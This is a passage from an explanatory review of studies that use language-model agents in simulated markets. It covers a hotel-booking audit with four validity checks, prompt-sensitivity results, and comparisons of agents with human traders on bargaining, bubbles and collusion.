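Without rules, the profit-maximising seller charges each guest as much as she will pay. She ends up no better off than if she had booked elsewhere, but welfare is as high as it can be, because the seller provides exactly the features that are worth more to her than they cost. Under the rules, guests gain 44.0 and the seller loses 68.5, so welfare falls by 24.5. A likely reason is that a seller who can't ask about budgets sometimes sets the wrong price. If late checkout is worth 30 to a guest and costs the hotel 10, a seller who knows this charges 30, and the sale creates a gain of 20. If the seller instead guesses 40, the guest doesn't buy and that gain is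 lost.

When the seller forces extras on guests, the same rules raise welfare by 18.7. A breakfast that costs the hotel 15 and is worth 5 to the guest lowers welfare by 10 each time she has to take it, and the conduct rule lets her decline it.

Guests gain 44.0 in both cases. A study that counted only buyers' gains, as in Microsoft's restaurant market, would report the same success for a rule that lowers welfare and a rule that raises it. Most or all of the 44.0 is money that the hotel would otherwise have had, though a platform that cares more about guests than about hotels could reasonably adopt the rules for that gain alone.

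Whether the rules create welfare therefore depends on how sellers behave. The seller that forces extras earns 43.2 less per guest than the profit-maximising one, so a hotel that knew every guest's tastes would have no reason to force them. A hotel that doesn't know its guests' tastes might sell everyone the same package. The test of the three instructions was meant to establish what kind of seller the language model was, but it couldn't do so.

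### The four checks

Zhu and Chang turned these problems into four checks that a simulated market should pass before anyone uses it to judge a policy.

| Check | Question | Verdict on the hotel market |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Do agents respond to their stated goal in the expected way? | Inconclusive |
| Protocol | Do the conditions differ only in the rule under test? | First version invalid, corrected version passes |
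| Stability | Is the effect larger than the variation between repeats? | Inconclusive |
| Accounting | Does the study report bookings, buyers' surplus, profit and welfare together? | Pass |

"Invalid" means a known design flaw rules out making the claim. "Inconclusive" means the question makes sense but there is too little evidence to answer it. Neither verdict means the rules don't work. A pass on one check doesn't make up for a failure on another.

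The checks are easy to apply to other experiments. Erlei and Meub's repair market does fairly well on the incentives check, since telling sellers to be fair nearly eliminated undertreatment. The mock shop's comparison of a web page with a text list fails the protocol check, because the prompts for the two also differed.

Passing all four would not show whether the agents would act the same way with real guests, particularly if they know they are in a simulation, as the vending-machine agents did.

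### Limits of the audit

The audit's firmest result came from changing the offer form, because the flaw is visible in the design and correcting it changed the numbers immediately. The tests of repeated conversations and profit instructions are too small to measure anything precisely, but they show that Zhu and Chang couldn't rely on the original result.

All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form. The buyer and seller were always the same model, which may have made them unusually cooperative. The choice of family may also have affected the results. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, buyers got 70% of the gains with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu tested different Qwen models, but their result suggests that another company's model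 might have bargained harder as the hotel.

The full set of 60 invented guests also included 43 with a negative outside option, who would accept a poor offer to avoid something worse. Two rounds of questions gave the hotel little chance to extract information, so the information rule had little to prevent.

Zhu and Chang work at the company Blossom AI and were auditing their own work. Their findings went against their hypothesis, so wishful thinking is less of a worry than usual, but another team might have found different faults.

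### Small changes in other simulations

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested sensitivity to the scaffold more systematically, running 12 small open models through five classic games and changing one feature of the set-up at a time. Some changes affected only the form of the instructions, such as presenting the history of play as a story instead of a table. Others affected their content, such as describing an agent as selfish.

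Changes of form made a statistically significant difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content did so in 56 of 111. But a few changes of form had very large effects, including two that a researcher might make without thinking. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points.

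Bin Tareaf also corrected one of his own conclusions. In one game, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to settle on a common name for something. Several models agreed immediately, and he concluded that they were recalling a known experiment rather than negotiating. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most models still agreed, but only after negotiating. He hadn't originally planned this change to the set-up, and added it only after reading the transcripts made him suspect the order of the names.

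The format of messages can also change who benefits. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and no text, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but the split shifted towards the seller with two of Google's models. Chupilkin had found that results were similarly sensitive to the rules of exchange.

### Agents compared with people

Many researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to predict how customers would react to a new rule. These agents have to behave like people, and the best test of that is to put both in the same market. A study of agents that firms will deploy doesn't need this resemblance. Liang and Xu argue that what matters there is whether the agents advance their principals' interests.

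Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 paid participants trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first can trade it for the second's green chip, gaining 30 cents while the second gains 40. Participants kept part of their gains, as the theory of induced value recommends. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of players controlled by a program written for the game.

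With three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed trading equal numbers of chips, which looked fair, but others often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. The special program made greedy offers and was often refused, but still did best, achieving up to 80% of the possible gains.

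GPT-4o's totals alone don't show that it would be a good substitute for a human trader. Its generosity could leave it with worse deals against a hard bargainer, although the study never had people and models trade with each other. The study covers only models from 2024; two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

Bin Tareaf compared his agents with published averages from human experiments. In the public goods game, people typically contribute about half their money at first and near 15% by the end. Eight of 11 models started close to half, but none ended close to the human figure, and seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. The match at the start may mean little, because half is an obvious first guess. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in both the first and last rounds of every run.

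His result for punishment is more worrying for anyone who wants to test rules on agents. People contribute more when they can pay to fine one another, but the option to fine significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. A researcher who tested the rule on those four models would have wrongly predicted that it lowers people's contributions.

He also tested incentives directly by changing the payoffs in a game where one player offers to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, refusing earned the second player 40 points, so that player should refuse anything less. Only one of the 12 models switched from refusing to accepting at the right point, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. All these models are small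 enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do much better.

Experiments with financial markets show that general claims about "language models" can quickly go out of date. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which people are known to create price bubbles. The asset pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value. The typical gap was about 5 with GPT-3.5 and less than 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that models trade more rationally than people and so shouldn't replace them in such experiments.

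Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, got a more mixed result with 15 models and a different human experiment. Six agents predict the price of an asset worth 60, and the price depends on their average prediction:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone predicts 60 and about 193 if everyone predicts 200, so optimistic predictions nearly come true. Some advanced models kept the price near 60, while other models produced bubbles much like those people produce. In markets that mixed different models, identical set-ups led to steady prices in some runs and repeated bubbles in others. Some of the steady models also began to follow trends when the agents around them did. A model's behaviour among copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a mixed market.

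Struski and colleagues also included Gemini 3.1 Pro in their repeat of Smith's 1962 trading experiment. In Smith's session, the spread of prices around the competitive level shrank by more than two-thirds over five rounds. With Gemini, it rose from 24.7% to 28.1%, and the share of possible gains that the agents realised fell from 83% to 72%.

This matters for research on collusion. Economists often treat prices above the competitive level as a warning sign, because human traders in such markets usually reach that level when they don't collude. In the last round, the competitive price was $2.00, and the average price was $2.24 with Gemini, $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. The agents could only post bids and offers, and their average prices fell on both sides of the competitive level, which looks more like poor trading than collusion. Struski and colleagues argue that researchers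 need to know what price agents reach without colluding before they can treat a high price as evidence of collusion.
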